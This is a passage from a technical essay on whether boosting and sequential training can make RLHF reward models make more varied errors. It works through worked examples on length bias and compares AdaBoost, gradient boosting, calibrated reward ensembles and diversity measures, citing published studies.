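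Later updates do not keep earlier rules at chance. By round 3, the length rule's weighted error has fallen from 0.50 to 0.31. After the third update it falls to 0.18, lower than the other two rules' errors, so a fourth round would choose length again. Kivinen and Warmuth describe a "totally corrective" version that keeps every earlier component at chance, but they present it mainly as a theoretical comparison and expect that it might sometimes overfit. Weights that do this may not exist. In the ten-pair example, no two of the three rules misrank the same pair, so giving each rule an error of one half would take a total weight of 1.5, but the weights must sum to 1.

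This decorrelation is also much weaker than a low error correlation between reward models. It relates one component to the preference labels, whereas error correlation relates two models' deviations from true quality to each other. Two consecutive components can still make the same mistake. Suppose a fourth rule misranks pairs 1, 2 and 9. Its weighted error in round 2 is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.25, or about 0.38. This is better than chance, so boosting could choose it next if the accuracy and clarity rules were unavailable. It and the length rule would both misrank pair 9.

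The property holds only on the reweighted training pairs. On the original ten pairs, length is still right 80% of the time. The calculation doesn't show how any component behaves on answers that a policy finds later, so experiments are needed to show whether boosted models make more varied errors on those answers.

### Gradient boosting with the Bradley-Terry loss

Gradient boosting starts from the loss instead of from a count of mistakes. Let R be the sum of the components so far and let m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) be its margin on a pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is

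ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^−m)

and its derivative is

dℓ/dm = −e^−m / (1 + e^−m) = −σ(−m)

A small increase in the preferred answer's score therefore lowers the loss at a rate of σ(−m), and so does an equally small decrease in the rejected answer's score. The residual for the pair is +σ(−m) on the preferred answer and −σ(−m) on the rejected one. The next round proceeds as follows:

1. Compute σ(−m) for every pair, using the current sum R.
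2. Fit a new component g to these residuals, usually by least squares.
3. Keep R fixed and find the scale η that gives R + ηg the lowest Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Add ηg to R, often multiplied by a small step size such as 0.1 to reduce overfitting.

If g is a neural network, a developer can merge the second and third steps by freezing the earlier components and training g directly on the loss of the whole sum, −log σ(m + u), where u is the gap in g's scores.

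RankBoost fits the same scheme with a different loss, e^−m. Schapire and Singer point to work by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (1998) that connects AdaBoost to logistic regression, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. The two losses treat badly misranked pairs very differently:

| Margin m on the pair | Pull under RankBoost, e^−m | Pull under Bradley-Terry, σ(−m) |
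|---|---|---|
| −4 | 54.6 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

RankBoost divides its weights by their total, so only the ratios in the second column matter. A pair with a margin of −4 counts 55 times as much as a tied pair. With the Bradley-Terry loss it counts about twice as much, because the pull can never exceed 1. This limits the damage if the label on that pair is wrong.

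Gradient boosting chooses the same three rules in the ten-pair example. All margins start at zero, so every pair has a pull of 0.5 and length fits best. Its best scale is ln 4, or 1.39, which leaves a pull of 0.2 on each of the first eight pairs and 0.8 on each of pairs 9 and 10. Both groups total 1.6, so here too length is uncorrelated with what remains to be learned. Accuracy comes next with a scale of 1.25, then clarity with 1.46, and the sum of the three scaled rules again ranks every pair correctly.

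The factor σ(−m) also appears in the gradient of an ordinary reward model, where *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as "a form of implicit hard-example mining". A single reward model therefore already learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. Boosting instead freezes the earlier components and trains a new one, with its own parameters, to correct their errors. For a large network that can already fit the pairs well, it's not obvious that boosting will find anything that training the first model for longer would miss.

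### A bias with no counterexamples

If the example is changed so that the preferred answer is longer in all ten pairs, length ranks every pair correctly, while accuracy and clarity make the same mistakes as before. AdaBoost's formula would then give length an infinite weight α. Schapire and Singer show that a finite best α exists only if the component ranks some pairs correctly and others incorrectly. Capping α would keep it finite, but the update would still multiply all ten pair weights by the same factor, and normalisation would restore them to 0.1. Every further round would therefore choose length again.

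Gradient boosting has a similar problem. If the length rule is added with a scale of 1, every pair has a margin of 1 and a pull of σ(−1), or 0.27. This residual is nonzero but the same for all ten pairs, so length still fits it perfectly, and further components only increase the weight on length.

The effect appears when a policy produces a long answer that is inaccurate and unclear. In the first version of the example, the boosted model gives this answer 0.69 and a short, accurate, clear answer 0.73 + 0.85 = 1.58. In the second version, it scores the long answer higher because only length counts. A seed ensemble scores the long answer higher in both versions. Boosting avoids this mistake only in the first, where pairs 9 and 10 provide evidence against the length rule.

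Real preference sets contain many pairs won by the shorter answer, so boosting could correct a reward model that relies too heavily on length. But the counterexamples also have to include answers like those the policy will produce. If a training set has many pairs won by the shorter answer but hardly any rejected answers of twice the usual length, boosting may correct the length bias among ordinary answers but not among very long ones.

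The form of the components also affects which corrections are possible. Freund and colleagues use threshold rules, so one component might give a point to answers of more than 100 words and another to answers of more than 300. If the second gets a negative weight, the total reward rises above 100 words and falls above 300. This could penalise padding, provided the training pairs include padded answers that lost. Freund and colleagues also developed a version that keeps the total weight of each rule positive, partly because unrestricted weights make overfitting easier. That version could reduce a preference for length but not reverse it.

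Boosting offers even less protection when the labels are biased. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, separates label error, which comes from the limits of human judgement, from the reward model's generalisation error. Boosting makes the model agree more closely with the labels, so if labellers consistently preferred padded answers, a boosted model would learn that preference more faithfully.

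The research problems AISI lists there include training reward models without human labels, finding internal signs of reward hacking, and testing whether researchers can detect deliberately flawed reward models. The list does not include boosting.

### Why components cannot vote

Each member of an ordinary ensemble estimates the whole reward. For example, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains several scoring heads on the Bradley-Terry loss, with one added term to stop their scores from drifting and another to stop the heads from converging on a single solution. It then uses the variance between the heads to measure uncertainty. A gradient-boosted component instead estimates the correction still needed after the earlier components, so its score is meaningful only when added to theirs.

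Suppose answer A has a true quality of 2.5 and answer B one of 1.3, and the boosted sum gets both exactly right:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Component 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | B |
| Component 3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | B |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.3 | A |
| Median | −0.2 | 0.2 | B |
| Minimum | −0.3 | 0.1 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.70 | 0.03 | B |

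Components 2 and 3 give A negative scores to correct the first component's slight overestimate. These scores don't mean that A is worse than B. The minimum and median discard most of the first component's estimate. The spread is larger for A because its first score is large and its corrections are small, as expected when boosting works. Neither the minimum, the median nor the spread is a cautious estimate of A's quality.

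The minimum and the spread also depend on how the developer divides up the training. Halving the step size and using about twice as many components would give nearly the same sum, but each component would contribute roughly half as much. The minimum and the spread would then change even though the model's final scores barely moved. The mean is the sum divided by the number of components, so it preserves the ranking but shrinks every difference in reward by that factor. This has the same effect on a policy as a proportionally stronger KL penalty.

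AdaBoost's components are closer to complete rankings, but they are no more suitable for voting on caution, because each only has to beat chance on its own weighted version of the pairs. The clarity rule, for example, had a weighted error of 15% when boosting chose it but misranked 40% of the original pairs. RankBoost may give a component a negative weight, which means the opposite of its ranking is more useful.

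In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a network to correct a fixed "prior" reward for a robot, such as a hand-written formula for the distance between its gripper and its target. They added the network's output, an offset between −1 and 1, to the prior and trained the network on preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the sum. The network also received the prior's score as an input. On a simulated button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward model learned from demonstrations led to a success rate of about 20%, while keeping that model fixed and adding a learned offset led to 100%.

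This resembles one round of boosting, although the prior need not have been trained on preferences. Most of the labels came from a scripted teacher and the tasks were physical, so the result is weak evidence about scoring text, but the design is still a useful illustration. Cao and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks for the offset. Adding the prior to each offset gives a complete reward, so the spread among the three totals, unlike the difference between the prior and an offset, could indicate uncertainty.

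Likewise, a developer who wants to measure disagreement among boosted reward models for language has to train several complete boosted sequences, for example with different seeds, and compare their sums. The sums need a common reference point, as the scores of ordinary reward models do. The formula for the error of an average then applies, with eⱼ as the error of the jth sum.

A fair test of boosting therefore compares complete boosted sums with complete ensembles that use the same amount of training. A sequence of three components should be compared with an ensemble of three reward models, and three such sequences with an ensemble of nine. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which builds its ensemble by repeatedly fitting a reward model to the remaining error, likewise counts one more fine-tuning pass for each model added. Boosted components must be trained one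 after another, whereas the members of a seed ensemble can all be trained at once. Both methods need every model to score each answer, so a weight-averaged reward model would still take less compute to run than either.

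## Do sequentially trained models make more varied errors?

No published experiment appears to compare boosted reward models with an ensemble of reward models fine-tuned from different seeds. The closest study trained reward models in sequence for a different purpose. Experiments on decision trees and image classifiers measured diversity in more detail, but on other tasks.

Researchers have also boosted language models that write text. In *LLMBoost* (2025), each new model trains on the gap between the correct next token and the probabilities that the earlier models jointly assign. Let e be that gap and g the new model's output. Adding g with a scale of λ changes the mean squared error to

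E[(e − λg)²] = E[e²] − 2λE[eg] + λ²E[g²]

This is lower than E[e²] for any λ between 0 and 2E[eg]/E[g²], as long as the new output tends to point in the same direction as the gap. The theorem in *LLMBoost* has this form. It covers only the error of the sum on the training signal, so it doesn't show whether the new model repeats the earlier models' mistakes elsewhere.

### Fitting reward models to annotators' disagreement

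In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues set out to build an ensemble that reproduces disagreement among people. If 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, reward models holding 75% of the ensemble's weight should rank A higher. The ensemble's predicted share for A is

p̂ = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, A) > rⱼ(x, B)]

The weights αⱼ are nonnegative and sum to one. The bracket equals 1 if model j ranks A higher and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over all pairs, where p is the share of annotators who chose A.

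Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so they add one model at a time. The first reward model trains on the vote shares themselves. Each later one trains on the residual ε = p − p̂, where p̂ comes from the models so far, with the loss

(ε − σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))²

After adding a model, the method refits all the weights to minimise the calibration error on the training pairs, whereas AdaBoost keeps the weights of earlier models fixed.

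Suppose three of four annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the first model ranks A higher. The predicted share for A is then 1, so the residual ε is −0.25. Adding a second model that ranks B higher, with a weight of 0.25, brings the predicted share to 0.75. The loss pushes the second model towards ranking B higher if the training data list the answers in random order. Reversing a pair changes the sign of ε and turns σ, the second model's probability for A, into 1 − σ. Averaging the losses for the two orders gives a minimum at σ = ½ + ε, which is 0.25 here. If the residual is zero, the minimum is at ½, so the second model favors neither answer.

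The residual also contains sampling noise. If 75% of all possible annotators prefer A, the share who prefer A in a random sample of four has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25/4, or about 0.047. A later component therefore learns partly from which four people happened to vote.

### Eight reward models from one checkpoint

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models in sequence on each of four preference sets, mostly starting from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The table's last column gives the average share of annotators who agreed with the majority on a pair.

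| Preference set | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Source of the votes | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | People | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | People | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | Reward models | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | People | 84% |

On new prompts, mixtures of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single deterministic reward model could achieve. A single model that always picks a winner must predict a share of 0 or 1, so for a pair with a 75% majority its error is at least 0.25², or 0.0625. The gains from adding models levelled off at around six.

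That floor is a weak baseline for judging boosting. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model converts score differences into probabilities, and a lead of about 1.1 points gives 75%. A seed ensemble could also beat the floor if its members happened to disagree on the same pairs that people disagree on. Halpern and colleagues did not compare their mixture with eight models that differ only in seed, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gain came from sequential training.

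To test whether the eight reward models had different preferences, the experiment used 50 new prompts, with 100 answers to each sampled from the starting Llama model. Every reward model ranked the answers to each prompt. The rankings were compared using Kendall's τ, which is the share of answer pairs that two models order alike minus the share they order oppositely. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones average 0. Each prompt's 100 answers form 4,950 pairs, and a τ of 0.5 means that two models order three quarters of them alike.

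The rankings differed within every ensemble, but least for Reddit TL;DR. Possible explanations are that Reddit TL;DR was the smallest preference set, that its annotators disagreed least, and that its reward models started from a version of Llama that had already been through RLHF. Another is that its prompts were posts to summarise, while the other three ensembles ranked answers about values and controversial topics.

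The appendix to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* lists the answers that each of the first five models scored highest for a few hand-picked prompts. For the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the first model's top answer was a careful paragraph and the third's was a single plain sentence. For the question of which sport is hardest, the first and fifth models appear to have had the same top answer, which began with ice skating, alpine skiing and base jumping. All the top answers were sensible and differed mainly in tone, emphasis and detail.

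Halpern and colleagues call the components "weak reward models" and prove a limit on how much weight extreme ones can hold, but the limit is so loose that a component could be far worse than an ordinary reward model and still satisfy it. On Reddit TL;DR, even the best possible model disagrees with a random annotator on about 16% of pairs. If the mixture's calibration error were 0.01, the theorem would rule out giving more than half of the weight to models that disagree on over 88% of pairs.

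It is also unclear how much of each network changed between models, because the main text describes keeping the Llama parameters frozen under a new scoring layer, while the appendix describes fine-tuning all of them. Either way, the eight models for one preference set share a pretrained base, so nothing in the procedure removes errors that come from that base.

### Different rankings and different errors

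These measurements on reward models show that sequential training can produce different rankings, but not that it produces different errors. In the four-annotator example, the second model learns to rank B higher because one person did. If A is the better answer, training the second model to represent the minority adds an error by design.

Two reward models can have highly correlated errors even when the correlation between their scores is low. Suppose each model's score is r = q + c + u, where q is true quality, c is an error both models share, and u is an error specific to that model. All of these terms are independent, and u has a variance of 1. If q has a variance of 0.8 and c has a variance of 0.2, the correlation is 0.50 between the models' scores and 0.17 between their errors. Swapping the variances of q and c leaves the correlation between scores at 0.50 but raises the correlation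 between errors to 0.44.

To see whether the models' choices differ, Halpern and colleagues used best-of-n as a stand-in for policy training. A test of shared errors would also have to score each chosen answer with an outside judge and check whether the other components overrate it. Eisenstein and colleagues did part of this by scoring each model's choice with reward models from other pretraining runs.

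### Why more spread need not help

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published an identity in 1995, now known as the ambiguity decomposition, that separates the value of diversity from its cost. For J models with scores rⱼ, an average score r̄ and a true quality q,

(r̄ − q)² = (1/J) Σⱼ (rⱼ − q)² − (1/J) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. This follows from writing rⱼ − q as (rⱼ − r̄) + (r̄ − q), squaring both sides and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The identity holds for each individual answer, whether or not the members' errors are independent. *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* (2019) proposes a similar split for verdicts that are either right or wrong.

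Two members are enough to show the trade-off:

| Errors of the two members | Mean squared member error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +3 and −1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| +4 and 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The spread rises from 0 in the first row to 4 in the second, but the average doesn't change. In the third row, the members are so much worse that the average is worse too. Only the last row improves on the first, because its members disagree without being less accurate.

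The identity also shows why a diversity score for gradient-boosted components means very little. For one answer in the earlier example, the three components gave 3.0, −0.2 and −0.3, which add up to its true quality of 2.5. Treating this sum as an average means multiplying each component by three, which gives 9.0, −0.6 and −0.9. The mean squared error and the spread of these values are both 21.1, so the components look extremely diverse because each is a terrible estimate of quality by itself.

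### Agreement between boosted decision trees

AdaBoost's components are classifiers that each give a complete answer, so researchers can compare them directly. Margineantu and Dietterich (1997), in *Pruning Adaptive Boosting*, looked for ways to keep only some of the decision trees that AdaBoost builds, since storing all of them took a great deal of memory. To compare the trees, they used a statistic called κ (kappa):

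κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two classifiers would agree if each answered at random but gave each answer as often as it normally does. Suppose two classifiers each call 90% of patients healthy. They would agree on 82% of patients by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 85%, κ is only 0.17.

Margineantu and Dietterich plotted each pair of trees as a point, with κ on one axis and the pair's average error rate on the other, both measured on the training examples. In these kappa-error diagrams, AdaBoost's trees formed a long diagonal cloud, from accurate pairs that mostly agreed to inaccurate pairs that often disagreed. The trees from bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the same examples, formed a tight cluster with much less diversity.

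Pruning the ensemble by keeping the pairs of trees with the lowest κ worked well on average across ten data sets, but keeping the trees whose training weights differed most, as measured by KL divergence, worked poorly. A change in what a component trains on therefore does not reliably indicate whether the component adds anything useful.

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) repeated the comparison on test data and added a method closer to changing a seed. The randomised trees all trained on the same examples, but at each branch the program picked at random among the 20 best ways to split the data. Across 33 tasks, AdaBoost was significantly better than the randomised trees on seven, worse on one and tied on the rest. It was significantly better than bagging on eight, worse on one and tied on 24.

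AdaBoost's trees were more diverse than the randomised trees, which were more diverse than the bagged ones. Greater diversity did not always come with a lower error rate. On the "sick" data set, AdaBoost had an error rate of 0.95%, compared with 1.33% for each of the other two methods. On "splice", AdaBoost again had the most diverse trees, but its error rate was 5.0%, compared with 4.0% for the randomised trees. Dietterich attributes this partly to the many inaccurate trees that AdaBoost produced.

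### What kappa leaves out

κ measures agreement between answers, and inaccurate classifiers agree less even when their errors are no more independent. Take two classes that are equally common, and two classifiers that each err on a fraction e of both. If their error correlation is ρ, exactly one of them is wrong with probability 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ). Chance agreement is one half, so

κ = 1 − 4e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

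| Error rate of each classifier | Error correlation | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.52 |

The pair in the bottom row looks more diverse by κ than the pair in the top row, even though its errors are correlated and the top pair's errors are independent. Some of the diversity in AdaBoost's kappa-error diagrams must therefore come from its components being less accurate, and the diagrams alone do not show how much diversity would remain if accuracy were held fixed.

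The Q statistic is closer to error correlation because it counts right and wrong answers. Let N₁₁ be the number of examples that two classifiers both get right, N₀₀ the number both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only one gets right. Then

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

Q is 0 when two classifiers' errors are independent. If both are right on 80 of 100 examples, both are wrong on 10, and each alone is right on 5, Q is 0.94. The ordinary error correlation for the same counts is 0.61, so Q and the correlation are not interchangeable.

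Shipp and Kuncheva (2002) studied this question for boosting in *An investigation into how AdaBoost affects classifier diversity*. In *A Study on Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Shipp (2004) measured Q as AdaBoost added up to 100 linear classifiers, quadratic classifiers or neural networks, and plotted Q beside the ensemble's average error.

In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten diversity measures, including Q, with ensemble accuracy in four experiments. Based on the results, they doubted that such measures help in building real ensembles. In *That Elusive Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva (2003) concludes that diversity alone predicts accuracy poorly. The ambiguity decomposition gives a reason to expect this, since ensemble error also depends on the members' average error, which a measure of spread leaves out.

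### Diversity that comes from wrong labels

Dietterich's experiments also show a harmful way for boosting to make its components differ. In nine of the data sets, he replaced a random share of the labels with wrong ones and retrained every ensemble. The table gives AdaBoost's wins, losses and ties.

| Compared with | No added noise | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| A single tree | 6, 0, 3 | 3, 6, 0 |
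| Bagging | 5, 0, 4 | 0, 6, 3 |
| Randomised trees | 6, 1, 2 | 0, 5, 4 |

On the "sick" dataset with 20% wrong labels, AdaBoost's trees were very diverse, with κ values near zero, but their error rates were near 45%, close to random guessing. The 560 mislabelled examples soon held half of the total weight, so each counted on average about four times as much as one of the 2,240 correctly labelled examples. As a result, later trees largely learned the wrong labels.

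Preference data can be at least this noisy. In the four sets that Halpern and colleagues used, a label from one randomly chosen voter would go against the majority on 16% to 37% of pairs. Some of these minority votes may reflect real differences in taste rather than mistakes. The Bradley-Terry loss limits how much a badly misranked pair can affect training, so noise should harm a gradient-boosted reward model less than it harmed AdaBoost. However, this prediction is based only on the loss function, and the AdaBoost measurements come from decision trees.

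### Rewarding disagreement during training

A developer can use a loss that rewards diversity instead of changing what each component trains on. The textbook chapter *Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* cites AdaBoost as evidence that weaker components can be worth using for the diversity they add, but it notes that methods built on an explicit measure of diversity have been less successful.

The classic explicit method is negative correlation learning, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed in 1999. It trains all the networks at once. If y is the target, network j minimises

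(rⱼ − y)² − λ(rⱼ − r̄)²

The loss therefore rewards a network for moving away from the ensemble's average. With λ = 0, each network trains independently. With λ = 1, the average of these losses equals the squared error of r̄, by the ambiguity decomposition. The networks then act as parts of one large model, and only their combined output is trained to be accurate. Any of them may be badly wrong as long as the others cancel its error, a weakness they share with gradient-boosted components.

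Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this kind of training on image classifiers, mostly in ensembles of four. One of their four methods reduces to negative correlation learning when the loss is squared error. They used a form of the decomposition that holds for any convex loss, in which the ensemble's loss equals the members' mean loss minus a diversity term that is zero only when all members agree.

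The effect of encouraging diversity depended on network size. It improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, an ordinary ensemble of three networks was 71.5% accurate, and accuracy fell to 71.1% and then 70.2% as training encouraged diversity more strongly. Discouraging diversity did little harm to ensembles of large networks, since 74% of 149 did as well as before or better.

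Abe and colleagues explain the harm by looking at which predictions changed. Large networks classify most images correctly and confidently, so most of the added disagreement fell on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. If all members already give the right class a probability near 1, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less confident. To make only the mistakes more varied, a training method would need advance information about which images the members will misclassify.

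Boosting uses labels to identify which training pairs the earlier components got wrong. New answers have no such labels, so a later component may change correct scores as well as incorrect ones.

### From image classes to reward scores

Abe and colleagues averaged predicted probabilities, whereas a reward-model ensemble averages scores. Suppose three reward models each score the better answer 3 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If training them to differ changes these leads to 5, 3 and 1, the average probability falls to 0.89, but the average lead is still 3 points because scores have no upper limit and the lead of 5 offsets the lead of 1.

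This matches an exception in the experiments, where encouraging diversity could help when large networks predicted an unbounded number instead of a class. But Abe and colleagues caution that even on tasks like these, one of the four methods can reach degenerate solutions, as Jeffares and colleagues found in concurrent work. Reward models fall between the two cases because they output an unbounded score but learn it from choices between two answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them.

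Diversity can help slightly when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks. When the members were equally good, mixing architectures gave slightly better results than repeating one architecture. But using stronger members improved results much more than adding variety. The best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions.

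The T5 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues show a similar pattern. On TL;DR, a single 770-million-parameter model had a higher win rate than an ensemble of five separately pretrained 220-million-parameter models, even though the ensemble had more parameters in total. A boosted sequence of small reward models would therefore have to beat both a single model of similar total size and an ensemble of small models with different seeds.

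## Why boosting may change little in a large reward model

Boosting theory starts from weak components, each only somewhat better than chance, so each leaves many errors for the next to correct. A language model with billions of parameters can fit most of its training pairs by itself, including mislabelled ones. Most experiments on boosting models that fit their training data this well used image and text classifiers, so much of what follows about reward models is an argument by analogy.

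### Residuals that fade

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair's weight in the next component's gradient falls from 0.5 when the current scores tie to about 0.02 when the preferred response scores 4 points higher. If the first component already gives nearly every training pair a wide margin, a second one has little left to learn.

How much better a reward model does on its training pairs than on held-out pairs depends on how long it trains. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), results on training and validation pairs improved together during the first pass through a set of dialogue preferences. In later passes, the training results kept improving while the validation results stalled or fell slightly. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" when its reward models were trained on the same data a second time. By contrast,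 Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes without a significant fall in accuracy on held-out pairs.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that minimising the log loss completely on a finite set of pairs can produce a large loss on new ones. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the only vote in the data is for A. The training loss keeps falling as the model scores A further above B. At a gap of 10 points it is almost zero, but the expected loss on a new vote is 4.0, compared with 0.67 at the correct gap of 0.4.

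However, longer training does not always widen the margins. *Secrets of RLHF* also reports that scores rose and the loss fell during training, while the margin between preferred and rejected answers barely changed. This can happen if the margins become more equal across pairs, because the loss falls more when a badly misranked pair improves than it rises when an easy pair's margin shrinks by the same amount.

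Boosting can work with small residuals, because RankBoost rescales its weights to sum to one and gradient boosting searches for the best scale for each component. But once a model fits almost all the pairs, those that still have a residual are the ones it found hardest, and many of them may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Ways to keep a residual

A developer can stop training the first component early, but the second may then learn only what the first would have learned with more training. A small step size makes the residual large again, but if the first component gave every training pair the same margin, the residual is the same on every pair. As with the length rule that fitted all ten pairs, the next component then gets no training signal to learn anything different.

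Small components leave larger errors, but boosting also requires components that can correct each other's errors. Linear scoring layers on one frozen network cannot do this, because their sum or average is another linear scoring layer. Components that change the network's internal representation, such as LoRA adapters, avoid this limit.

A more promising remedy is to compute residuals on held-out pairs. The developer divides the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others. Suppose the first component scores the preferred response 4 points higher in every training pair, but in 25% of held-out pairs it scores the rejected response 4 points higher instead. The average residual is then 0.02 on the training pairs and 0.26 on the held-out pairs.

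Not all of that larger residual can be learned. If 75% of people prefer A to B and the model already predicts 75%, each vote for A leaves a residual of 0.25 and each vote for B leaves a residual of −0.75. These average to zero, but a flexible component can still fit the individual votes. Splitting the data also leaves each component with fewer pairs to train on.

The closest test of the idea comes from image and text classification. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trained a network's feature extractor on one part of the data and its classification layer on another. The method compared well with strong alternatives on groups of examples that ordinary training handles badly. Because it produces one classifier rather than a boosted sum, the result is better evidence for using fresh data than for boosting.

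### Why reweighting can lose its effect

RankBoost and AdaBoost reweight the training examples so that their components differ. This works when a model cannot fit every example, because the weights then affect which ones it gets wrong. If a network can fit all of them, reweighting may change little.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They used 17 weightings, ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the answers.

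They also compared reweighting with changing the seed. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over nine seeds, and on average 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image. Among networks with the same weighting but different seeds, 78% agreed. So reweighting changed the answers no more than a new seed did, although voting had already removed some of the seed noise from the 82% figure.

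The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, which is closer to how developers make a reward model. For the image classifiers, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. The strength of the weighting then depends on how strong the penalty is, which makes the weighting's strength hard to set.

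Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of this fading. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the theory to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their argument is easiest to see for a linear model f(x) = θ · x with more parameters than examples, trained on the squared error. Each training step is

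θ ← θ − η · Σᵢ qᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · xᵢ

where qᵢ is the weight of example i and η the learning rate. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs xᵢ to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that training can reach this way fits all the examples. The weights change the route to that point but not the point itself. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, where ordinary training and two reweighting methods ended with the same parameters.

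They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. An L2 penalty helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, again regardless of how the training examples are weighted.

In this idealised setting, if a reweighted component starts from the same base as the first and trains until it fits every pair, it ends up identical to the first. The theorem for squared error doesn't apply to gradient boosting, which changes the targets instead of the weights. But if the first component fits its targets exactly, the new targets are all zero, so the second component learns to output zero.

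The version that freezes the first component and trains the second on the Bradley-Terry loss of the sum is closer to reweighting. When the first component's margin m is large,

log(1 + e^−(m + u)) ≈ e^−m · e^−u

where u is the second component's gap. The frozen score acts as a weight of e^−m on the pair. Zhai and colleagues cite a related finding on classifiers, that adding a fixed term to the outputs affects the course of training but not where it ends.

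These theorems assume linear or extremely wide models and very long training. Developers often train a reward model for only one pass over the data, when example weights can still affect the result, so boosted components won't necessarily become copies of each other. The theorems are still a reason to check for copying, and a simple way is to compare two components' rankings after one pass and after several.

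### Two-stage training that did help

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of reweighting that improved deep networks considerably. The method, JTT, trains a first model for a limited number of passes and lists the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model on data in which those examples appear several times.

They tested it on four tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The table gives accuracy on all test examples and on the group with the lowest accuracy. Group DRO, in the last column, uses each training example's group.

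| Task | All: ordinary training | All: JTT | Worst group: ordinary training | Worst group: JTT | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs | 95.6% | 88.0% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | 82.4% | 78.6% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 92.6% | 91.1% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

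The gains came from counterexamples already in the data. The first model misclassified 87.5% of the training images that showed waterbirds on land. These images made up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set but 19.1% of the model's mistakes. The choice of images within each group hardly mattered, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group.

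For a reward model that overrates length, the corresponding group would be pairs in which the shorter answer won. If the first model got many of these wrong, a second model could learn from them. If the data had no such pairs, or the first model had memorised them, the list of mistakes wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues stop training the first model early to avoid this memorisation, and on Waterbirds their method worked best when that model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data.

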